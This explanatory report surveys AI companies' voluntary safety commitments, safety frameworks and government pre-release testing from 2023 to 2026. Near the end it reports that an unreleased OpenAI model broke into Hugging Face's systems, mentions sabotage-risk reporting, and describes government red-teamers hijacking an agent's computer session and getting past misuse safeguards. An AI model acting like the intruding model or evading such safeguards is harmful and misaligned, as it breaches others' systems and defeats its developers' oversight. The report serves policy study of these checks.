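The average across all 30 indicators was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Amazon and Meta each scored 67%. None of the other ten scored above 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The averages for each commitment varied even more:

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarking | 4 | 92% | Eight companies got full marks because they had no relevant audio or image models |
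| Public reporting | 7 | 64% | All 16 described capabilities; five reported tests for severe dangers |
| Research on social risks | 4 | 55% | Google alone earned every point |
| Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing with government |
| Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered all the listed dangers |
| Major social problems and education | 3 | 35% | No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI |
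| Rewards for outside reports | 2 | 34% | Eight companies scored zero |
| Weight security | 3 | 17% | Eleven companies scored zero |

The companies' public reporting fits the theory that companies keep promises when they gain from doing so. Every company published a description of what its model can do, which also advertises the model. Far fewer published the results of tests for severe dangers, which might deter customers.

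Default points raise the average slightly. Excluding watermarking for the eight companies without relevant models, and model-weight security for Palantir, lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%.

### How much the scores prove

A zero means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough published evidence, and only the reporting commitment obliged companies to publish anything. A company that scored zero may still have done some of the work. Apple, for example, stated in a technical report that it had used manual and automated red-teaming, with internal and external participants. It still scored zero on all three red-teaming indicators because it did not explain which dangers the tests covered or give enough detail about how they worked. Apple had also signed the commitments only five months before the cut-off date.

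Companies also have good reason not to disclose how they protect their weights, since a detailed description could help a thief. The study's most striking number, the 17% for weight security, is therefore fairly weak evidence of broken promises. The 34% for rewarding outside reports is stronger evidence, because a bug bounty works only if people know about it, and a company that has one has good reason to advertise it.

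The points that companies did earn can be misleading too. Cohere got credit for external red-teaming because it took part in a public red-teaming challenge. IBM hired an outside company to test its model but got no credit because it did not describe the work. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children through its role in a task force, but the study's source for this dates from 2019, four years before Salesforce signed the commitments. Meta earned the same point for working with child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues explain that they gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them.

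OpenAI's bug bounty is harder to judge. Wang and colleagues gave the company full marks for rewarding outside reports, but a few months earlier Transformer had found that the programme excluded problems with OpenAI's models. OpenAI may have widened the programme in between, or the two assessments may have applied different standards.

Some commitments did not suit the companies that signed them. The commitment to protect unreleased model weights matters little for a company that mainly builds products on other developers' models. It covers Meta's Llama models only until Meta publishes their weights. A low score in such cases is due more to the White House's decision to give nearly the same list to 16 different businesses than to the companies' conduct.

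The scores also cannot show whether signing changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues had no scores from before July 2023 and did not score any company that stayed out, such as xAI, so they lacked the kind of comparison group that researchers used to study pollution. OpenAI might have scored 83% without signing. NYU Stern's point about testing suggests that companies would have done at least some of the credited work anyway.

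### Why the early signatories did better

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 45% for the eight that signed in September. Wang and colleagues think a better match between the commitments and the early signatories' businesses is a more likely explanation than extra time to publish evidence, because both groups had more than 15 months.

The paper found a larger gap between members and non-members of the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry association in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. These six companies had the six highest scores and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten.

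These findings are nearly the same, because the early signatories were the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, below the average for the companies that signed in September. One company is too small a sample to settle the question, but its score does not support the idea that signing early made the difference.

It is also uncertain whether the Forum itself helped. The Forum published technical reports partly meant to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Membership earned points directly on two of the information-sharing indicators, but removing them narrows the gap by only about three percentage points. A simpler explanation is that the members include the largest and best-known AI developers, which have more staff to run tests and write reports and face more public scrutiny. The commitments were also written with companies like them in mind.

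### What Wang and colleagues would change

The paper's first recommendation is to make commitments precise by stating both the goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. It also recommends fitting commitments to each company or its role in the industry. A later set of White House commitments, on sexual images made without consent, did some of this in 2024 by giving Meta and Microsoft different obligations to reflect their different platforms.

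Finally, Wang and colleagues want the public to be able to check whether companies keep their commitments. A company could, for example, publish a report six months after signing on what it had done about each one. Anthropic already had a web page that matched its actions to its promises. Wang and colleagues did not accept some other companies' claims. Meta, for example, counted the material it published about its models as information sharing, but they gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure.

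These are reasonable proposals, but a six-month report would still be the company's own account. To show whether a commitment had changed anything, the report would also need to describe what the company was doing before it signed. Some companies may have signed in 2023 because the wording required so little of them, so a stricter, more precise text might have attracted fewer signatures.

### The reporting duty in Executive Order 14110

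On 30 October 2023 Biden added a compulsory element. Most of the White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 also applied to developers. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. The order told the commerce secretary to start requiring reports within 90 days, by 28 January 2024.

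The duty applied to companies that were developing, or showed an intention to develop, "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model counted even if its developer had added safeguards against such uses. Companies had to tell the government about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected that training from attack
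- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected them
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done to make the model safer

Anyone who acquired or built a very large computing cluster also had to report its location and power.

Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the order covered any model whose training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the developer trained it mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The threshold for a computing cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. A cluster of that size, running at full speed, would reach the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold in about 11.6 days.

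A company could work out in advance whether it would cross a computing-power threshold. That was a clear improvement on the commitments, which applied to models "overall more powerful" than others and left companies to judge what that meant. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, so a capable model trained with less of it could fall outside the rule.

The duty was still narrow. Until official testing guidance existed, Section 4.2's requirement to report test results covered only tests a company had chosen to run. The section gave the government no power to block a release and did not provide for publishing the reports.

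Most public information about compliance concerns the agencies. In January 2024, the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun using the Defense Production Act to require reports from developers. In July, it said that agencies had completed on schedule the tasks due within 270 days. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 that would have made the reports quarterly, but had not adopted it when Biden left office.

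The reports went to officials, so outsiders could not use them to score companies as Wang and colleagues did with the commitments. The lack of public reports may also have made the government seem less well informed than it was. Wang and colleagues credited only OpenAI and Anthropic with sharing non-public information with the government, because of their August 2024 testing agreements. But the order also required any other developer it covered to send its test results to the Commerce Department, whether or not the developer told the public.

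Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, less than a year after the deadline for starting the reports. As Wang and colleagues note, the 2023 commitments remained in place, but the White House had never set up a way to monitor them.

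## 2024: the Seoul safety pledges and what became of them

Sixteen organisations made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. These commitments said what a company should do when a test found something dangerous, which the White House commitments of 2023 had not done. Nine of the organisations were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), Naver and Samsung (South Korea) and Zhipu (China). Magic, Nvidia, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, bringing the total to 20.

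### What the companies promised

The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), repeats the substance of the eight White House commitments and adds new ones. Before the next summit, in France in February 2025, each signatory would publish a safety framework explaining how it manages severe risks. The framework would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain how the company chose them. If a company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

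No earlier pledge to a government had gone that far, at least on paper. But each company chose its own thresholds, tested its own models and judged whether its own safeguards were good enough. Governments would have a say "as appropriate". Companies could also change their approach later if they published their reasons, so a signatory could weaken its framework until it required very little and still comply with the text.

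The British and South Korean governments organised the pledge together. When Computer Weekly asked Britain's technology department whether voluntary commitments were enough, the department replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

### Who published a framework

Publication is the easiest part of the pledge to check. METR's public list showed 11 frameworks in early 2025, one of which, xAI's, was only a draft. Nvidia had added a twelfth by March, when METR (2025) compared the frameworks. The number was still 12 in December 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework as promised.

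Two of the eight had published something narrower. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR listed nothing from the other six: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, still had no public framework in June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models, whose signatories must give regulators a framework.

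All six members of the Frontier Model Forum published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 signatories. The Forum's members had also scored highest on the White House commitments, probably for the same reasons.

The Seoul deadline probably led some companies to publish safety frameworks. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs in 2023, so the summit did not prompt those. But METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three companies, and its update seven months later covered nine more. Some of the nine might have written a framework anyway. Even so, the number that appeared around the deadline is better evidence of an effect than anything available for the 2023 commitments.

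### What the frameworks contain

Most frameworks consist of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls "if-then commitments". If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain safeguards in place. OpenAI's framework, for instance, has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" level if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to make a known weapon, and OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" level if, for example, it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI must then have safeguards even during development.

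The wording of each company's thresholds affects which models cross them. OpenAI compares the help a model gives a novice with what was possible using the tools available in 2021, a baseline that stays fixed as AI improves. Meta's thresholds depend on whether its AI would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a model might stay below them because a competitor's model could do the same.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) recorded what each of the 12 frameworks covered in December 2025:

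| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that do not |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

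The distinctive promise at Seoul was to set thresholds, and to stop both development and release if necessary. By METR's count, only six of the 20 signatories had frameworks that addressed all three points: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The count did not measure how firmly each framework did so.

### How good the frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the 12 frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team, from the nonprofit SaferAI, drew 65 weighted criteria from those industries' practices, scored each framework on every criterion, and published its reasoning for all 780 scores. The median overall score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%.

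These numbers are hard to compare with the much higher 53% average for the White House commitments, because Wang and colleagues scored companies against their own promises, while Stelling and colleagues scored documents against standards that older industries took decades to develop. A more useful benchmark is 54%, the score a hypothetical company would get by copying the best existing practice on every criterion. The typical company could triple its score using only practices that already exist.

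The largest gap was in governance, meaning who makes decisions and who checks them. The best practice would score 75% on governance, while the median score was 20%. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and most did not mention an executive in charge of risk. Vague thresholds may be excusable because nobody yet knows how to measure some AI risks, but companies have long known how to run internal audits.

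Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies do not commit to specific actions in critical situations. They "may consider" pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. No company scored 25% or higher for stating how much risk it would accept. An outsider therefore cannot predict what a company would do in a crisis or tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

The study acknowledges several limits. It scored what companies wrote, and a company may do more or less than it wrote. It gave credit for making a commitment rather than for the commitment's quality, and the scoring involved judgment. The criteria also came from an earlier proposal by some of SaferAI's own staff, so a company with a different but sensible approach could score badly.

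The *AI Safety Index* covers companies' conduct as well as their documents. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, has seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators. The fourth edition used evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- |
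| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | C- |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F |

Four companies' grades fell, three stayed the same and only Meta's rose. These changes are not a clean measure of decline, because the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military work, and one new expert had joined the panel. OpenAI's fall was also tiny. Its score of 2.28 is just under the 2.3 needed for a C+, and one passage of the index gives it a C+.

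The index depends mostly on what companies disclose, and the institute cannot verify their claims. Its section on frameworks uses SaferAI's list of indicators, so the index is not fully independent of the SaferAI study. A few indicators, such as whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, reflect the institute's own outlook. Still, both assessments put Anthropic first and criticise unclear thresholds and weak independent oversight.

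### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic publishes a log of its changes, which makes its policy the easiest to follow over time:

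| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Extends the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to six. An ability to replicate autonomously now leads to more tests instead of automatically requiring stricter safeguards. |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes. Drops a promise to define the tests for each safety level one level in advance. |
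| 2.2, May 2025 | Excludes more kinds of insider from the threats that its stricter security standard must withstand. |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the general promise to pause. Adds regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases. |
| 3.2, April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to govern the company, request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Requires disclosure of cuts to the public risk reports. Guarantees the uncut reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. |

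The 2024 revision followed a review in which Anthropic listed four ways it had fallen short of its own policy. For example, it had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show what it can do. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk, which is plausible. Few companies publish such a list. But Anthropic dealt with the late tests partly by doubling the time allowed, which a company cannot do when someone else sets the deadline.

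Version 3.0 was a much bigger change, and Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for it. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Second, governments had done less than Anthropic had hoped. Third, one company alone might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards needed at higher levels. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

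Anthropic could have defined the higher safeguards loosely enough to be sure of meeting them, but it said that this would defeat the purpose. Instead, it rewrote the policy before its models became capable enough to require those safeguards.

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says Anthropic cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone, because if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. Semafor reported that an executive put it more bluntly, saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

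Anthropic still promises to delay a model in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are roughly models that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. In the first situation, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong case that it has contained the catastrophic risks. Anthropic would then have to match those competitors' precautions.

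This leaves out the most likely situation, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The old promise would also have put Anthropic at the greatest disadvantage in that situation. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it has not promised to.

A serious argument for the change is that a pause by one company might achieve little and would remove a relatively careful developer from the front of the field. But every developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause. The pollution agreements had the same free-rider problem, but companies had to give up much less to keep them. Anthropic notes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses and others race ahead, has not yet happened.

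Outside reactions were mostly critical. Zhang and colleagues quote METR's policy director, who called the change "more evidence that society is not prepared" for catastrophic risks from AI. He worried that without clear thresholds, danger could build up so gradually that nobody would react. One of the *AI Safety Index*'s reviewers said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the index still gave Anthropic its highest grade for a safety framework.

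The new policy is hard to call a breach of the Seoul commitments, because they let a company revise its approach if it explains why, and Anthropic explained its changes at length. But the commitments include a promise to stop, with no exception for what competitors do, and on that point Anthropic now promises less than it did in 2024.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI made its framework partly conditional on what competitors release in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic did. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new version, OpenAI might release a model that posed a "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium risk". The update also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks, leaving biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself.

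OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. Experts disagreed about it, though some praised the company for publishing it at all. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a detailed critique, described the new structure as more sensible and approved of its attention to models that might act against OpenAI's wishes inside the company. But it criticized the framework for not saying how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked, and concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

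By December 2025, Google DeepMind's framework had expanded to cover harmful manipulation and misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) as well as weapons, hacking and automated research. Its commitment to pause is less certain. METR found that version 3.0 included conditions for halting both development and release, but a reviewer for the *AI Safety Index* thought the company had effectively voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions. They may have looked at different versions, or METR may have counted wording that the reviewer considered too weak to matter. The index includes a similar criticism of Meta.

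According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both suggested that no single developer could slow down without help from regulators. By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive had said he would support a pause. But as the Future of Life Institute points out, they would stop only if companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

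The law may be a newer reason for caution. California can now fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so an ambitious promise carries a risk it did not carry in 2024. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish separate documents to meet legal requirements, which lets them keep some of their voluntary promises apart from those a regulator might enforce. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires.

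### What happened when models approached the thresholds

The frameworks have changed what companies do, at least when the cost was manageable. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the threshold for helping people with basic technical training make weapons. As a precaution, it turned on stricter protections, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic says it developed these filters to comply with its policy, and that their cost was reasonable. Other companies later adopted similar ones.

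On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the next threshold, for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming difficult to rule out and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy.

OpenAI faced a harder test in August 2026, when early results for a coming model, Astra, were so strong that the company could not rule out the "Critical" level for cyberattacks. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in secure systems, or attack well-protected targets, with little or no human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite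 Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that the company also paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold.

These delays are the best evidence that a voluntary framework can restrain a company, because a company that delays risks falling behind its competitors. But the framework was not the only cause. In July another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which gave OpenAI a reason to tighten its security regardless of the framework. OpenAI said the new measures were not solely a response to the break-in.

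OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds. Anthropic had rewritten its policy at a similar point, but OpenAI's practice has so far become stricter. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model and now required stronger evidence of safe behaviour throughout training, which slowed its releases.

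Nearly everything known about these decisions comes from the companies that made them, though OpenAI said in August that it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra's hacking abilities before release.

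## 2024 to May 2026: government testing of models by agreement

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed memoranda with the US AI Safety Institute that let the government examine some AI models itself, where it had previously relied on developers' own reports. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* noted that the agreements went deeper than the White House commitments because of this access.

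### What the 2024 memoranda covered

The memoranda provided for access to major new models and for joint research on how to measure a model's capabilities and reduce its risks. The institute also planned to work with the UK AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025) to suggest safety improvements to both companies, which did not have to accept them.

When NIST announced the agreements, it did not explain who could publish test results or what either side could refuse. Since the memoranda were not legally binding, a company could presumably withhold a model from testing.

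Test results could be published, as they were for OpenAI's o1. The American and British institutes jointly tested the model before its release on 5 December 2024. NIST then published a technical report and a shorter overview, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*.

### New priorities in 2025 and three more companies in 2026

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on 3 June 2025 that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers, but its tests would focus on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons. It would also look for hidden weaknesses in foreign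 AI systems and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology.

The testing changed less than Lutnick's language suggested. The office went on evaluating models, although Axios had expected it to turn from safety to speeding up AI. The Tom's Hardware article *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* described the office's core work as largely unchanged.

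Officials renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. They did not announce which terms had changed.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements, although it had signed both the White House and the Seoul pledges. The new agreements cover research as well as tests before and after release, and they allow tests in classified settings. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes. Their involvement is useful because CAISI's own remit is to lead unclassified evaluations, and some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons risk is secret.

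The announcement came one day after reports that the White House was considering an executive order on reviewing models before release, possibly making such reviews compulsory. Officials were already worried about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model, and the companies may have expected some form of review. The reports themselves did not cause the agreements, because companies cannot have negotiated them in a day.

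By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. If it did all of them after August 2024, it averaged about two a month, a lot for a small office. The number alone does not show how thorough the tests were or whether any company changed a model because of them.

### Weaknesses that government testers found

The best evidence on that point comes from two accounts the companies published on 12 September 2025, OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

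| Testers | What they tested | When | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Security of ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user | After release, following early access | Fixed the weaknesses within one business day |
| UK institute | OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | From two months before the first release | Changed the product, its enforcement of the rules and its filters |
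| CAISI and the UK institute | Anthropic's filters for dangerous requests and answers, on models such as Claude Opus 4 | Before and after release | Repaired individual weaknesses and redesigned the system after one finding |

CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. Its testers at first thought OpenAI's other protections made the weaknesses harmless, but they kept working and developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. If they had been limited to a single round of tests with a fixed end date, they might have stopped after concluding that the weaknesses were harmless.

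The British work on biological misuse ran from May to August 2025, with meetings about once a week. The testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards, and the testers tried again. By the end, the testers could still get past the safeguards, but doing so took sophisticated methods and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded.

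Government testers helped Anthropic check whether the kind of filters that its safety framework had led it to turn on for Claude Opus 4 worked. After one of their discoveries, Anthropic redesigned its filters, because fixing only the attack they had found would have left similar ones open.

Anthropic also worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a filter for conversations about nuclear misuse. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* reports that the filter was already running on Claude and that early results were good. Anthropic planned to share the approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum. The government contributed expertise in nuclear weapons, to which a private company has little lawful access.

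These are the companies' own accounts, and both companies benefit if people believe voluntary cooperation works. But the agencies did not dispute them; NIST credited CAISI's research with "concrete security improvements" at both companies, and the AI Security Institute directed readers to the two accounts.

British figures suggest that safeguards have improved more widely. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between one generation of models and the next, roughly a 40-fold increase. Testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tried. The companies were also working on safeguards themselves, so the institute can claim only part of the improvement.

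### Whether a rule could have done the same

A law can order a company to hand over a model by a certain date, but it is much harder to write one that makes engineers meet testers every week, build special versions for them and disclose known weaknesses to them. The companies did all of this voluntarily, giving testers unreleased safeguards, models without the usual protections, and internal documents. Anthropic concluded that deeper access led to more sophisticated discoveries, and OpenAI concluded that ongoing work could achieve more than a single test before release.

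The strongest point in favour of testing by agreement is that a company could obey an access rule and still give the testers very little help if it regarded them as opponents.

However, the evidence does not show that a legal duty would have prevented the cooperation. American nuclear plants have a regulator that can shut them down, and they also open themselves to inspection by INPO, the industry's own safety body. A law could set a minimum level of access and leave companies free to offer more. The risk is that they would offer only the minimum, and nobody has tested this with AI developers in the United States.

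The cases are also limited in how far they generalise, because in each one the company wanted what the testers wanted. OpenAI's customers do not want attackers to take over their computer sessions, and OpenAI could fix the problem in a day. Neither company describes delaying or cancelling a release because of a government finding. That would be a much harder test of cooperation, because the company would have to give up sales or let a competitor get ahead.

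### A small office with no statute behind it

CAISI cannot make anyone act on its findings. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* pointed out in July 2026 that neither AI companies nor other federal agencies had any legal obligation to listen to it. Congress has not written its role into law, so a president or commerce secretary can change its duties or close it. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and authorise $20 million a year.

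The U.S. center's current budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Transformer's figure for 2026 was higher, about $15 million, because it included a share of a loan from a government technology fund. Transformer estimated that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff.

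The difference may already affect results. Transformer reviewed the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and found several weaknesses credited to the British institute but none to CAISI. CAISI may still have found some, since a company might omit a discovery that the government considered sensitive. But the good results of 2025 are not a reliable guide to CAISI's current work. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

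Most of CAISI's findings on American models remain unpublished. It has published assessments of models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Anyone can download the Z.ai model, GLM-5.2, so CAISI did not need the developer's permission to test it. CAISI does need permission to test an unreleased American model, and a developer may be less willing to share one if the published results would embarrass it. Secrecy can also be sensible when a weakness hasn't been fixed. But it prevents outsiders from telling whether a test was thorough or whether the company acted on the findings.

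The government has been secretive even about the agreements. By 11 May 2026, six days after announcing the three new agreements, the Commerce Department had removed the announcement from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The department gave no explanation. In June the administration reportedly stopped CAISI from publishing any of its assessments.

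The office has also had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. The White House forced him out after four days in April 2026. Officials were reportedly uneasy about his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. Chris Fall replaced him and resigned about three months later. Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* reported that the Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent institute, became acting director, and the office still had no permanent director in November.

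Turnover like this probably matters more under voluntary agreements than it would under a statute that required companies to hand over models regardless of who was in charge. A company that chooses to share unreleased work needs to trust the people who receive it and expect them to still be there in six months.

CAISI had little influence on the main federal decisions about AI models in mid-2026. In June the Commerce Department temporarily restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI appears to have run tests only days earlier, but Transformer found that a contest among the president's advisers shaped the outcome far more than the tests did. The National Security Agency, not CAISI, was responsible for choosing the models for review under Executive Order 14409.

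In October the White House planned to put three senior CAISI officials under its own direction. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* attributes the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the change could bring the testers more influence and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since working closer to the president would make it easier for the officials to reach him and for him to overrule them.

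### British access, granted and withheld

The British institute has more money and a steadier record than CAISI, but it depends even more on developers' consent, because most of the models it wants to test come from American companies. Before the AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic promised to let the institute evaluate their latest models before release, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?*.

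The promise was slow to take effect. In 2024 Politico reported, citing people close to the matter, that neither OpenAI nor Meta had let the institute test the models they were about to release. Anthropic had released Claude 3 without giving the institute time to test it, and only Google DeepMind had reportedly provided early access. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said testing before release was a nice idea but very difficult to carry out. Nick Clegg of Meta objected to separate tests in every country and said his company's main relationship was with the US institute. Meta is not on the Ada Lovelace Institute's list, so it may not have broken a promise.

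The AI Security Institute's first published test results, in May 2024, covered models that were already public, according to its *Fourth progress report*. Access then improved quickly. In August, MeriTalk reported that the institute had tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. The joint test of OpenAI's o1 followed in December, and much deeper work with both companies followed in 2025. No change in British law required any of this. The companies may have become more willing to give access because the testers were now finding problems that the companies wanted to fix.

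In September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first, although it had given the institute access to the previous version, Mythos 5, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said that only certain US organisations could use the model. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

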